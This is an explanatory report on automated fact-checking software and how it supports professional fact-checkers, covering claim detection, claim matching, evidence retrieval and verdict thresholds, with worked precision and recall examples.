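# Automated Fact-Checking for Human Fact-Checkers: Labour Saved, Over-Reliance and Misuse

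## How fact-checking is done and which steps have been automated

Automated fact-checking uses software to find factual claims, gather evidence about them and judge whether they are true. It is modelled on the work of professional fact-checkers and mostly meant to help them. These fact-checkers examine public statements by politicians, news outlets and social media users, and publish what they find. Since the 1920s, some American news magazines have employed people to check articles before they are printed. Checking what others have already said in public became a separate profession only in roughly the past two decades.

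Fact-checking is a small profession and short of money. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (2026) found nearly 440 fact-checking projects worldwide, more than double the total ten years earlier but about 4% fewer than the year before. Of the organisations surveyed for Poynter's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 45.3% reported falling revenue and only 22.6% called their finances sustainable. This makes labour-saving software attractive, but how much labour it can save depends on what fact-checkers' work involves.

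### One claim, from the radio to the published article

Suppose an employment minister says on the radio that youth unemployment has fallen by a third since her government took office. A fact-checker handles this claim in six steps: monitoring, claim detection, claim matching, evidence retrieval, verdict and written explanation.

Fact-checkers first have to notice a claim, which they do by monitoring what people say in public. Micallef, Armacost and colleagues (2022), in *True or False*, interviewed 21 fact-checkers from 19 countries, all of whom followed several channels, from television debates to tips sent in by readers. An Argentine fact-checker said that people could not cope with 300 reader requests a day. Software now does much of the monitoring. Full Fact, a British charity, built tools for its own staff that it now shares with more than 40 organisations in 30 countries (*How AI can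 help fact checkers*, 2025). The tools collect newspapers, broadcasts, online videos, social media posts and parliamentary records, transcribe speech live, and process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday.

Most of those sentences are useless to a fact-checker, so claim detection picks out the ones that can and should be checked. Full Fact defines a claim as the checkable part of a sentence, and its software sorts claims into types such as quantities, cause and effect, and predictions. It discards predictions because nobody can verify them yet. This sorting cuts the day's material from hundreds of thousands of items to tens of thousands. Another model scores each remaining claim for "checkworthiness", the likelihood that it deserves a fact-checker's time. The minister's sentence contains a number and comes from a member of the government, so it would probably rank high.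 People still choose which claims to check, considering how far each has spread and how much harm it could do. Editors decide in larger organisations, and the whole team decides in small ones.

Next the fact-checker needs to know whether anyone has checked the claim before. A Polish fact-checker quoted in *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) found this search the most cumbersome part of the job, because most earlier checks come from abroad and are in other languages. Claim-matching software converts each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for earlier claims whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Full Fact found that this method alone often confused different people or places, so its engineers added a component that recognises names and trained another model to estimate the likelihood of a match. For the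 minister's claim, the software might find a check from last spring, when she said that youth unemployment had fallen by a quarter. The fact-checker could use that article to find the data, but its verdict might not hold for the new figure.

Evidence retrieval is the search for documents that bear on the claim. The fact-checker finds the statistics office's table, which shows that 300,000 young people were out of work when the government took office and 200,000 are now. The arithmetic is right, but the first figure comes from the worst quarter of a recession, and 40,000 of the missing 100,000 gave up looking for work, so the office no longer counts them as unemployed. To establish this, the fact-checker asks the ministry which figures the minister used and consults labour economists, who disagree with one another. Software can turn the claim into search queries, rank the results and extract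 relevant passages, but it may search the wrong sources. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) reports interviews with ten professionals, who wanted primary sources such as court documents and raw official data, and who compared sources with one another. Automated systems tended to rely on news articles and Wikipedia, and to assess each document separately. A search on the minister's words could easily return a dozen news reports that repeat her claim.

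Fact-checkers then give the claim a label, called the verdict. In this example, "mixed" would be fair because the figure is correct but gives a misleading impression. Fact-checkers seldom decide the verdict alone. A Nigerian fact-checker told Micallef and colleagues that at least three colleagues read each of his reports before publication, and at one Polish organisation in the study by Warren and colleagues, the whole team has to agree. The software for this step, a claim-verification model, takes a claim, usually with evidence, and outputs a verdict. If the model received only the statistics office's table, "true" would be a reasonable output. To reach "mixed", it also needs the material on the recession and on people leaving the labour market, so failing to retrieve that material can cause a wrong verdict.

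The last step is writing the article, which sets out the claim, the evidence and the reasoning, with links, so that readers can retrace the check. Several fact-checkers in the study by Warren and colleagues used chatbots to polish or summarise their text. Automating the whole article is a newer goal. CheckThat!, a long-running research competition in automated fact-checking, added this task in 2026. Entrants receive the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and their systems must produce an article with citations. Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026), in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, report that in their earlier evaluations model-written articles were considerably worse than those by experts, above all in building a coherent argument from the evidence.

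A fact-checker in Kyrgyzstan told Micallef and colleagues that most claims take two to three days to check, though the easiest take an hour and the hardest a month or more. Writing accounts for little of that time. A fact-checker in Kazakhstan allowed half an hour to write the article and another half hour to edit and publish it. Much of the delay comes from other people, so software that drafts an article in seconds does not shorten it. Officials are slow to answer, experts are busy, and in poorer countries the necessary report is often not online. A British fact-checker said it can take days to learn from a government press office what its own statistics mean.

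### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers evaluate the automated steps with a few standard quantities, which are easiest to explain using claim detection. Suppose the minister's interview has 100 sentences, and an experienced editor would want 10 of them checked. The software flags 12 sentences, including 8 of the editor's 10.

Precision is the share of flagged items that the software rightly flagged: 8 out of 12, or 0.67. Recall is the share of items it should have flagged and did: 8 out of 10, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

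F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A program that flagged all 100 sentences would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, so its F1 would be only 0.18. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a program that flagged nothing would be right about 90 of the 100 sentences but would miss all 10 it should have flagged.

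To evaluate predicted verdicts, researchers often report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class of verdict. A rare class therefore counts as much as a common one. A model that scores 0.9 on false claims, 0.6 on true claims and 0.3 on claims without enough evidence has a macro-F1 of 0.6, so the average alone doesn't show how badly it handles the last class.

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and the operator can choose which to favour. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, ran their system on 174 claims less than a day old and compared its verdicts with those of seven professional fact-checkers. When they required 75% of the evidence to support a claim before the system labelled it as supported, the precision of that label was 0.88. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance, with an F1 of 0.83. They suggest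 avoiding false positives in routine work and aiming for recall during high-stakes events, when missing a claim does more harm.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Dierickx, Lindén and Opdahl (2023), in *Automated Fact-Checking to Support Professional Practices*, reviewed 267 papers and found F1 scores in 92 of them, ranging from 5% to 99.6%. Those papers set different tasks on different data, and some of the models had learned peculiarities of their training examples, which raised their scores but doesn't help them check new claims. F1 also gives errors of the same kind equal weight, so an error about a vaccine counts the same as one about a football result.

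### From trained classifiers to language models with search

Until about 2022, developers usually built a separate classifier for each step. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into fixed categories. ClaimBuster, published in 2017, was the first system for detecting check-worthy claims. It sorted sentences into non-factual ones, unimportant factual claims and factual claims worth checking, using clues such as sentence length, parts of speech and the names of people and places. Later systems adapted BERT, a Google language model already trained on a large body of text. Full Fact used BERT during the 2019 British election to sort the claims that each party made.

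Much research on automating verdicts relied on FEVER, a dataset of 185,445 claims made by altering sentences from Wikipedia. A typical system retrieved Wikipedia articles, selected the sentences closest to the claim and classified them as supporting the claim, refuting it or giving too little information. This made experiments orderly but differed from how fact-checkers work. The Central European fact-checkers whom Hrckova and colleagues interviewed never used Wikipedia to verify anything.

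In *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers*, Nakov, Corney and colleagues (2021) surveyed the technology from the fact-checker's side, drawing on Full Fact's interviews with fact-checkers from 24 organisations. The fact-checkers wanted help with finding claims, spotting repeats of claims they had already checked and locating evidence. Most did not expect to use automatic verification in the foreseeable future, and some thought no machine could supply the intuition it requires. Yet researchers had put considerable effort into systems that predict a verdict, often without showing evidence a fact-checker could inspect, while the matching of repeated claims had received attention only recently. The survey concluded that fact-checkers' wishes and researchers' priorities overlapped only partly, and blamed a lack of collaboration in defining tasks and building datasets. The later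 review by Dierickx and colleagues similarly found that only about a fifth of its papers considered the people who would use the tools.

A single large language model can now extract claims, write search queries, read the results and explain a verdict from written instructions, whereas earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples. Full Fact added a generative model to its claim matching because such a model needs far fewer examples and adapts more easily to new languages. Arya and colleagues built a system that sends queries to the web, judges whether each relevant document supports the claim and combines those judgements into a verdict. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing test datasets.

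The newest systems are agents, which plan and carry out a series of searches on their own. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), the digital-literacy writer Mike Caulfield described leaving an agent to check 82 photos from X overnight. He judged the results better than what one person in a thousand could do. Caulfield built the agent and graded it himself, so his account is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it shows how much of the process now runs without a person.

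That makes some earlier statements about the technology look dated. Nakov and colleagues wrote that verifying arbitrary claims required an understanding of the world that AI lacked, and as late as February 2025 Full Fact said it never asks a model whether a claim is true, because no model could answer reliably. Another obstacle Nakov and colleagues listed, that some claims require interviews, has held up better. The reason for the minister's choice of starting date, for example, may not be in any document a search can find.

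### Who decides, and who uses the result

In assisted fact-checking, software does part of the work and a person decides the verdict. In fully automated fact-checking, the software issues the verdict without a person reviewing it first. The same model can be used for both. It might give a fact-checker a draft verdict on the minister's claim, with the statistics table attached, and the fact-checker would then ring the ministry. Or it might show "mostly true" to the public while the minister is still on air.

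Some designs fall between these descriptions. Squash, an experimental system from the Reporters' Lab, transcribed live speeches and displayed existing fact-checks that it matched to what the speaker had just said. People had written the fact-checks, but nobody reviewed the matches before viewers saw them, so the matching was fully automated under the definition above. PolitiFact reported in 2022 that Bill Adair, who presented the idea to other fact-checkers as a step towards instant fact-checking, acknowledged that the system made transcription errors and that some claims had no existing fact-check to match.

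Newsrooms, including independent fact-checking organisations, have mostly chosen automation that assists fact-checkers rather than replaces them. The practical reason, according to Nakov and colleagues, is that fact-checkers depend on readers' trust, which a few wrong verdicts can destroy. In *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) find that fact-checking organisations are increasingly adopting generative AI to support their verification work.

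Platforms have a different problem because they receive far more posts than any staff could read. In 2020, Facebook described a tool that used readers' flags and the content of replies to predict which posts were false, and learned from fact-checkers' feedback. Its owner, Meta, has since ended its paid fact-checking programme in the United States. Automatic labels become more tempting when fewer people are available to review posts. The director of a Polish fact-checking organisation told Warren and colleagues that a tool that marked content true or false without explanation would amount to censorship.

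Readers can also use fact-checking software directly. In 2020 they could install BRENDA, a browser extension that checked a highlighted passage, and now many ask a chatbot such as Grok on X. Both give a fully automated verdict, and readers usually have less time and training than a fact-checker to find any mistakes in it.

Anyone who deploys or judges such a system therefore needs to know how much labour it saves, who trusts it too much and who can abuse it. The estimate of labour saved should account for the time spent checking the output and waiting for a ministry to call back. Fact-checkers on a deadline and readers on their phones may both trust the output too much. A minister's supporters could plant false pages for the search to find, and an operator could tune the verdicts in the government's favour.

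## Choosing what to automate and finding the claims to check

Anyone planning to use fact-checking software should first decide who will use its output, what they will do with it and what they hope to achieve, because the answers determine which mistakes matter. A newsroom that receives a list of possible claims each morning can skip a bad suggestion in seconds. If a platform labels posts automatically, a wrong label reaches everyone who sees the post.

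### What researchers built the software for

Researchers have often left these questions open. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, examined the 100 most cited papers on a running list of research into fact-checking and related tasks, such as detecting rumours. Two of the three researchers read the introductions and recorded what each team wrote about whose statements the software would analyse, who would act on its output, who would own it, how people would use it and why. In a complete account, for example, journalists would use a media company's classifier to sort politicians' claims by urgency, in order to limit misinformation.

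Few papers came close to that. Most presented their work as a way to limit misinformation, but 56% described its use vaguely. A paper could have several purposes, so the figures that follow overlap. In 31% of the papers, the software would identify misinformation, but the papers did not say what would happen next. In 19%, the stated aim was to fight misinformation, but no use was described at all. In 14%, the aim was to help debunk misinformation, but it was unclear whether the software would assist fact-checkers or replace them. Among the clearer purposes, full automation was the most common at 22%, ahead of assistance for people who write fact-checks at 18%. Only 8% of the papers aimed to help readers directly.

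Even clear purposes often didn't fit the method. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval. At least half of them therefore classified claims without looking anything up. Such a model has to judge a claim from its wording, its source or other people's reactions to it. The employment minister's sentence about youth unemployment would read exactly the same if the figure were invented. (Warren and colleagues later cited the 81% as papers that relied "solely" on classification, which is more than the original figures support.)

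Schlichtkrull and colleagues also checked whether papers cited evidence that their proposed uses would work. Only 18% of the clear accounts cited any such research, and none of the vague ones did. In one case, the cited paper had only suggested that full automation might be a relevant task. About half of the clear accounts named the people who would use the output, compared with at most 7% in any vague group. The coding covered only introductions and abstracts, and highly cited papers tend to be old, so the results describe how researchers justified an influential body of work. A paper with a vague introduction may still have led to a useful tool.

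More recent papers seem to aim at assistance more often. In *Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?*, Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) built a program to do the same coding and ran it on 102 papers from 2023 and 2024.

| What the papers proposed | 100 highly cited papers | 102 papers from 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated fact-checking | 22% | 7.8% |
| Assisting people who write fact-checks | 18% | 27.5% |
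| Identifying claims | 36% | 55.9% |
| Producing justifications for verdicts | 9% | 21.6% |

The direction of this shift is plausible, but its size is uncertain. People coded the older papers and a language model coded the newer ones. On papers that people had also coded, the model's F1 score was only about 0.50 for full automation and 0.57 for assistance. Chamoun and colleagues also report a rise in papers that promise debunking without specifying who does it. The model sometimes defaulted to that category in uncertain cases, which may account for part of the rise.

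### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers have clearer ideas about which tasks they would automate. Hrckova and colleagues followed their interviews in Slovakia, Czechia and Poland with a survey of 24 fact-checkers from 20 European countries. Respondents rated how often they faced each of 13 problems, from 1 to 6, and how difficult they found it, from 1 to 5. The researchers multiplied each problem's two median ratings, so a severe problem that came up several times a day would get the maximum score of 30.

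The highest scores went to problems in monitoring and in searching for evidence, especially in official documents, videos and statistics. Fact-checkers also wanted help finding other versions of claims they had already debunked. One said this search took about half of the team's time. They had little trouble deciding verdicts and enjoyed doing it, and the researchers concluded that automating this step was not urgent.

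This scoring method underrates tasks that an organisation has given up for lack of staff, because it treats infrequent tasks as unimportant. Large organisations rated image analysis and monitoring messaging apps as more pressing than small ones did, but the interviews suggest that small organisations had nobody to do this work. A developer who treated the scores as a measure of demand would overlook what small newsrooms might do if the work took less staff time.

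For *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers*, Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 journalists, fact-checkers and managers, most of them Nordic, and got a similar list. The interviewees wanted tools to monitor social networks, follow political debates on air, collect claims and link them to existing fact-checks, and verify material in context, above all video. *Journalism and Fact-Checking Technologies* (Dierickx and Lindén, 2023), a later article from the same project, reports that seven interviewees named searching social media for claims as one of their most repetitive and time-consuming tasks. "Finding claims. It's really boring. I just want to work," said a Norwegian fact-checker, who also asked the researchers not to make the job too automated.

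The ten professionals in the study by Warren and colleagues also trusted AI far more to find claims than to judge them. Six of them used AI tools to look for claims, and most saw no need to know how these tools worked, because a poor suggestion did little harm and they could compare several tools. They expected automated verdicts to be biased or to miss nuance, and demanded to see the evidence and reasoning behind them. A Ukrainian journalist doubted that software could explain a misrepresented quotation, because that takes cultural and social background knowledge.

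Most of these interviews took place in 2022 and the latest in mid-2024, so the doubts about automated verdicts partly concern weaker software than exists now. The case for starting with claim detection is less dated, because the work is still tedious and a mistake still does little harm.

Fact-checkers who want a tool don't always use one. None of the Central European interviewees used the available claim detectors. Nordic fact-checkers often hadn't heard of the tools on offer, had no time to learn them, or already had something that did the job. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that his organisation could no longer afford the premium features of tools that find claims in live debates.

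### From speech to a list of claims

To find claims in a radio broadcast, a newsroom's software first transcribes it and splits the transcript into sentences. But people on the radio don't speak in self-contained sentences. The employment minister might say, "Youth unemployment was a disgrace when we came in. It's down by a third." The second sentence contains the claim, but its subject is in the first. A good system therefore gives the model some of the surrounding text, or has a language model rewrite the claim so that it stands alone.

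A classifier then scores each sentence. It represents the sentence as a list of numbers, *x*, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The program learns both from thousands of sentences that people have labelled as worth checking or not, adjusting *w* and *b* until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. A newer system may instead give a large language model written instructions for finding the claims. In either case, the newsroom receives a ranked list or every sentence above a chosen threshold.

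Hrckova and colleagues suggest adding a step before this one, in which software picks out whole articles or posts that deserve attention. The software would have to rely on what is known when a post appears, because much of the damage is done by the time shares and comments show that the post is popular. Several fact-checkers complained that existing tools, such as the one Meta gave its partners, put too much weight on posts that had already spread widely.

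Dubawa, a West African fact-checking organisation, built a claim detector for radio. *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation* (Ohamadike, 2026) cites a survey of 38 African countries in which 59% of people got news from the radio at least a few times a week. *Unmasking "Fake News"*, a poster that Okewunmi, Akinremi and Anipah presented in Accra in 2023, describes Dubawa's system. A script records chosen programmes on a schedule, a transcription service designed for African accents turns them into text, and a model extracts claims for human fact-checkers to review. The team recorded 390 hours of four talk shows in Nigeria and Ghana.

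A fine-tuned version of Ada, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, reached 88% precision and 87% recall. BERT, an older model from Google, reached only 42% precision and 66% recall on the same task.

These results probably overstate how well the system works. The dataset combined 250 claims from the radio recordings with 7,976 sentences from ClaimBuster's collection, of which 1,994 were claims, so every sentence that wasn't a claim came from ClaimBuster. A model could do well partly by learning to recognise Nigerian and Ghanaian talk radio, and the test would not show how often it flags ordinary chat between a host and a caller. Claims also made up 27% of the data, which is probably far more than on a real talk show.

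### When few sentences are worth checking

The share of sentences worth checking has a large effect on how useful a detector is. Imagine a newsroom whose software processes 10,000 sentences a day, of which 1%, or 100, are worth checking. The detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of the other sentences:

- It finds 90 of the 100 sentences worth checking and misses 10.
- It also flags 5% of the remaining 9,900 sentences, which makes 495 false alarms.
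- The editor receives 585 sentences, of which 90 are useful.

Precision is therefore 90/585, or about 15%, although the detector is right about 95% of all sentences. The cause is the size of the two groups: 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a small one. In general, if *p* is the share of sentences worth checking, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate,

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

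The same detector would look much better on test data that contained more claims.

| Share of sentences worth checking | Flagged per 10,000 | Useful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |
| 27% | 2,795 | 2,430 | 87% |
| 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| 1% | 585 | 90 | 15% |

If the Dubawa test data had the same share of sentences worth checking as the whole dataset, the model's precision of 88% and recall of 87% imply a false-alarm rate of about 4%. On a station where 1% of sentences were worth checking, precision would drop to about 17%, even if the model performed as well on radio speech as on the test sentences.

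A precision of 15% may still be good enough. The editor in the example reads 585 sentences instead of 10,000 and finds 90 of the 100 useful ones, whereas 585 sentences picked at random would contain about six. The time saved depends on how quickly the editor can dismiss bad suggestions. The editor could also raise the threshold. If that cut false alarms to 1% and recall to 70%, the list would shrink to 169 sentences, 70 of them useful, and the software would miss 30 claims instead of 10. A team that can check only three claims a day might gladly accept the extra misses.

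Larger operations can't rely on a threshold alone. Full Fact's tools process about a third of a million sentences a day, so a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce more than 16,000 useless suggestions daily. Larger operations therefore also need to sort claims by type and rank them, and each newsroom needs to filter for the speakers and subjects it covers. A prospective user would learn more from the share of suggestions that fact-checkers took up than from the volume processed, which shows the tools' reach.

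### Recognising a claim someone has already checked

A keyword search of a fact-check archive often fails because the same claim can be worded differently. For example, "youth unemployment has fallen by a third" and "a third fewer young people are out of work" have few words in common. Claim-matching software instead compares vectors that represent the sentences' meanings.

A language model splits the sentence into words or parts of words and gives each a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list several times based on the rest of the sentence, so that "fallen" next to "unemployment" gets different numbers from "fallen" next to "tree". Averaging the lists gives one vector for the whole sentence, usually with several hundred numbers. Developers train the model on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, adjusting it until the vectors in each pair point in nearly the same direction and the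 vectors of unrelated sentences point in different directions.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose each vector had only three numbers and the minister's claim was (3, 2, 0). The archive holds a fact-check about youth employment at (3, 1, 0) and another about a football transfer at (0, 1, 4). The claim's similarity to the employment check is 11 / (3.61 × 3.16), or 0.96, and its similarity to the football check is 2 / (3.61 × 4.12), or 0.13. The software would suggest only the employment check.

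Comparing sentence vectors can fail when sentences share a subject but make different claims. Each sentence below could have a vector very close to that of "Youth unemployment has fallen by a third".

| Sentence in the archive | Why the old verdict may not apply |
|---|---|
| Youth unemployment has risen by a third. | The direction is reversed. |
| Youth unemployment has fallen by a quarter. | The figure is different. |
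| Unemployment has fallen by a third. | It covers people of all ages. |
| Youth unemployment in Spain has fallen by a third. | It concerns another country. |
| It is a myth that youth unemployment has fallen by a third. | The speaker rejects the claim. |

Even an identical sentence can mislead if someone said it two years ago, since the statistics have changed in the meantime.

Developers usually deal with this in two stages. The software can calculate vectors for the whole archive in advance, which lets it search many thousands of fact-checks almost instantly and pick out the closest few dozen. A slower model then processes the new claim together with each candidate and estimates whether they make the same claim. Processing them together makes it easier to detect a changed number or a "not", but would take too long for the entire archive. Full Fact's extra check on names, described earlier,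 serves the same purpose.

How accurate the matching has to be depends again on who sees the results. A fact-checker who receives five candidates can pick the right one or reject them all. Squash, the Reporters' Lab's system for live speeches, showed matches to viewers without a fact-checker reviewing them first. It also relied on several uncertain steps in sequence. Suppose the transcript preserved 90% of the claims, fact-checkers had already covered 30% of them, and the software found the right fact-check in 80% of those cases. Viewers would then see a correct fact-check for only about 22% of claims (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8). Better matching could raise that to 27% at most, because no software can match a claim that nobody has checked. The Nordic fact-checkers interviewed by Dierickx and colleagues in 2022 wanted a similar tool, but for their own use, to find claims in broadcasts and link them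 to published fact-checks.

The archive of past fact-checks is often the weak point in claim matching. Central European fact-checkers rely heavily on work from abroad, since false stories tend to reach them from larger countries. One told Hrckova and colleagues that Russian trolls send stories to Poland by way of Germany, because Poles distrust Russian sources. The software must therefore match a Polish sentence to its German equivalent, which requires a model trained on several languages. Most of the available datasets that Hrckova and colleagues reviewed covered a single language, and one English dataset had only 1,610 pairs of claims and fact-checks. They then built a larger multilingual dataset and a search tool based on it.

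Fact-checks also have to be in a form that software can find. ClaimReview is a standard set of tags that search engines use to identify the claim an article checks and its verdict. One organisation tried it on fifteen claims and found that filling in the fields by hand took too long. Small organisations are therefore more likely to be missing from the archives that others search.

Matching software can also start from a finished fact-check and look for more posts that repeat the claim, the search that took up half of one team's time. It must then tell posts that spread the claim from posts that mock or correct it, since both contain nearly the same words.

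### Who decides what is worth checking

A claim detector learns what is "worth checking" from the people who labelled its training sentences. Researchers usually define a check-worthy claim as a factual statement whose truth would interest the general public. Fact-checkers also apply other standards, and they don't always agree with one another. None of the Central European organisations in the interviews had general written guidelines for choosing claims. They considered how topical or controversial a claim was, and used intuition to estimate its likely effect on society and on their own audience. Some admitted that it helped if they liked the subject.

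Fact-checkers consider more than a claim's wording when deciding whether to check it. Some prefer to take on influencers, while others leave them alone because their followers retaliate. One small Nordic team avoids checking the same politicians repeatedly, and sometimes stays silent to avoid publicising a false story. A classifier trained on such a team's published work would treat every claim the team had deliberately ignored as uninteresting. Warren and colleagues warn that automation could magnify existing biases in the choice of claims. A newsroom can reduce the problem by writing down its criteria, labelling a few hundred sentences from its own sources and measuring how closely the software's labels match.

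When a platform supplies the list of claims, it decides much of what gets checked. In its partnership with fact-checkers, Meta sent them posts that users or its own software had flagged, and its rules excluded politicians' claims and political advertisements. Fact-checkers told Dierickx and Lindén that they didn't know how the software picked posts. A Danish newsroom manager said, "I don't know if they even know how it works themselves."

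### Claims the software misses

The ten missed claims in the worked example are probably not a random selection, because real errors are seldom independent. Software that can't process a speaker's accent will miss a claim the third time for the same reason it missed it the first time. Random misses would do little harm, because politicians repeat themselves. If the software had an independent 90% chance of catching a claim each time, it would completely miss a claim made three times in only one case in a thousand.

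Accents and languages account for many of these repeated failures. The Nigerian journalist in the study by Warren and colleagues said that most AI tools couldn't understand him. Central European fact-checkers found Meta's tool less relevant in Slavic languages, and some set up fake profiles that followed suspicious pages so that Facebook's recommendations would lead them to more. Even a transcription service made for African speech has trouble with names. In one of the Dubawa team's examples, it turned a remark about the Nigerian politicians Atiku and Wike into "Article did not pick Wicket as his running mate". The software still recognised a claim, but a search for earlier fact-checks about either man would probably fail.

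The form of a claim also matters. The Nigerian journalist noticed that, during live debates, Full Fact's tool picked out figures and words such as "highest", "lowest" and "most". That is one user's impression, but it fits a system that sorts claims into types such as quantities. The tool may be less likely to flag an insinuation made without a number, or a false story built up over several harmless sentences. Some fact-checkers deal mainly with recurring stories of this kind, and a tool that scores one sentence at a time doesn't help them much.

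Other claims never reach the software. Much misinformation circulates in private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, which newsrooms can't legally or technically monitor, so they depend on readers to forward it. In the survey by Hrckova and colleagues, ten respondents asked for a tool to collect and rank such tips, and ten wanted one to follow trending claims on YouTube. Dubawa built a WhatsApp chatbot that people can ask about a claim they have received. Ismail's *Building AI That Knows Africa* quotes the chatbot's developer, Monsur Hussain, as saying that it has verified more than 6,000 claims and that people in over 32 African countries have used it. These numbers show demand, but not how often the chatbot's answers were right. Fact-checkers could also use the questions to learn what is circulating in private.

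Finding a detector's misses is harder than counting its false alarms. In the worked example, the 9,415 sentences that the software didn't flag contain only 10 worth checking, so an editor who read 500 of them at random would more likely than not find none. A more efficient method is to start from claims found in other ways, such as through readers' tips or other organisations' fact-checks, and look up whether the software processed them and what score it gave them. Sorting the misses by language, speaker and subject then shows whether they are scattered or whether the software keeps missing claims by the same people.

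## Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict

Once a newsroom has chosen a claim, software can look for evidence and propose a verdict. Arya and colleagues designed RealTiCheck for claims less than a day old, when evidence is scarce and journalists have only hours to decide. The system searches the web, filters the results, judges each document against the claim and combines the judgements, and each of these steps can go wrong separately.

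### Searching, filtering and judging documents

Suppose a post says that a fire has closed the country's largest port. RealTiCheck searches the web for news about the claim. The wording of a search matters because ordinary search engines rank pages by relevance to the query, and a relevant page may not show whether the claim is true. Searching for the port authority's statement or the day's ship arrivals is more likely to find the answer than searching for the text of the post, which will mostly find pages that repeat it.

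Some claims need evidence from several pages. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a keyword search can easily miss it. A vector search may find passages with different wording but is less reliable for exact names and figures. Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the two ranked lists. A common formula gives a document 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A document ranked third on both lists gets 2/63 (0.032) and so ranks above a document that comes first on one list but is missing from the other, which gets 1/61 (0.016).

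Newer systems often let the model read the first results and then search again. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several such procedures, including an agent that chose its own searches, on 293 claims. The more elaborate procedures called the model two to nine times as often but were not consistently more accurate. All used the same fairly small model (nine billion parameters), and a stronger one might make better use of the extra searches.

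Instructions on how to search have produced clearer gains. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) condensed the published guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse into instructions for a model to use as it works. These cover tasks such as breaking a claim into parts and checking whether two sources are independent. The instructions raised accuracy on a standard set of real claims by 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and most of the gain came from the search stage. GPT-4o Mini with the instructions scored 3.4 points higher than the larger GPT-4o without them, and cost about 61% less.

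Limiting RealTiCheck's search results to mainstream news raised its macro-F1 by 5.9%, limiting them to documents relevant to the claim raised it by 14.7%, and doing both raised it by 19.1%. Relevance probably matters so much because the system later calculates what share of the documents support the claim. If four out of five relevant articles support the port claim, the share is 80%. Adding ten articles about other fires and ports, none of which support the claim, would cut the share to 27%.

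Restricting the search to mainstream news removes rumour sites, but for a claim about a fire at a port, it could also remove the port authority's own website or the local paper that first reported the fire. An average score can hide this drawback. Fact-checkers prefer primary sources, so a newsroom might keep a list of official sites that always pass the filter.

The system then judges the remaining documents one at a time, checking whether each supports the claim. This keeps the task simple and leaves a record that a person can check. However, it would fail on the Acme claim, because none of the three passages supports that claim alone. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gives the model up to eight passages at once, so the model can combine them, but this makes it harder to tell which passage led to the verdict.

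### Why majority voting did worse than a threshold

The last step is to combine the separate judgements into one verdict. An obvious method is a majority vote, which labels a claim as supported if more than half of the documents support it. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that this often did worse than choosing a different threshold for the share of supporting documents.

The port claim suggests a likely reason. Suppose the search finds ten relevant articles. Three report that the authority has closed the port, and seven describe the fire without mentioning whether ships can still dock. A majority vote rejects the claim by seven to three, although none of the articles contradicts it. With a threshold of 25%, the three supporting articles are enough to accept the claim.

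A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Imagine that each article about a true claim has a 40% chance of confirming it, because many reporters write about something else. Each article about a false claim has a 10% chance of appearing to confirm it. If the articles are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance that a claim with ten articles gets the label "supported":

| Rule | Supporting articles needed | True claims labelled "supported" | False claims labelled "supported" |
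|---|---|---|---|
| 25% threshold | 3 | 83% | 7% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 17% | less than 0.1% |
| 75% threshold | 8 | 1% | less than 0.1% |

The majority vote misses five out of six true claims here. Its only advantage is that it almost never accepts a false one. The best threshold depends on the percentages, and there is no general reason for it to be 50%.

### Results on new claims and the choice of threshold

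RealTiCheck's six-day comparison with professional fact-checkers was a more realistic test than the existing benchmarks, because the fact-checkers judged each new claim on the evidence available at the time. In this test, the "supported" label had a precision of 0.88 at a 75% threshold and an F1 of 0.83 at a 25% threshold. RealTiCheck reached an F1 of 0.87 on claims where the fact-checkers were unanimous, so some of its apparent errors probably concern claims that professionals also find ambiguous.

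These are good results for such new claims, but a sample of 174 is small. If the system had labelled 50 claims as supported and 44 of those labels were right, its long-run precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Six days of news also can't represent every kind of event.

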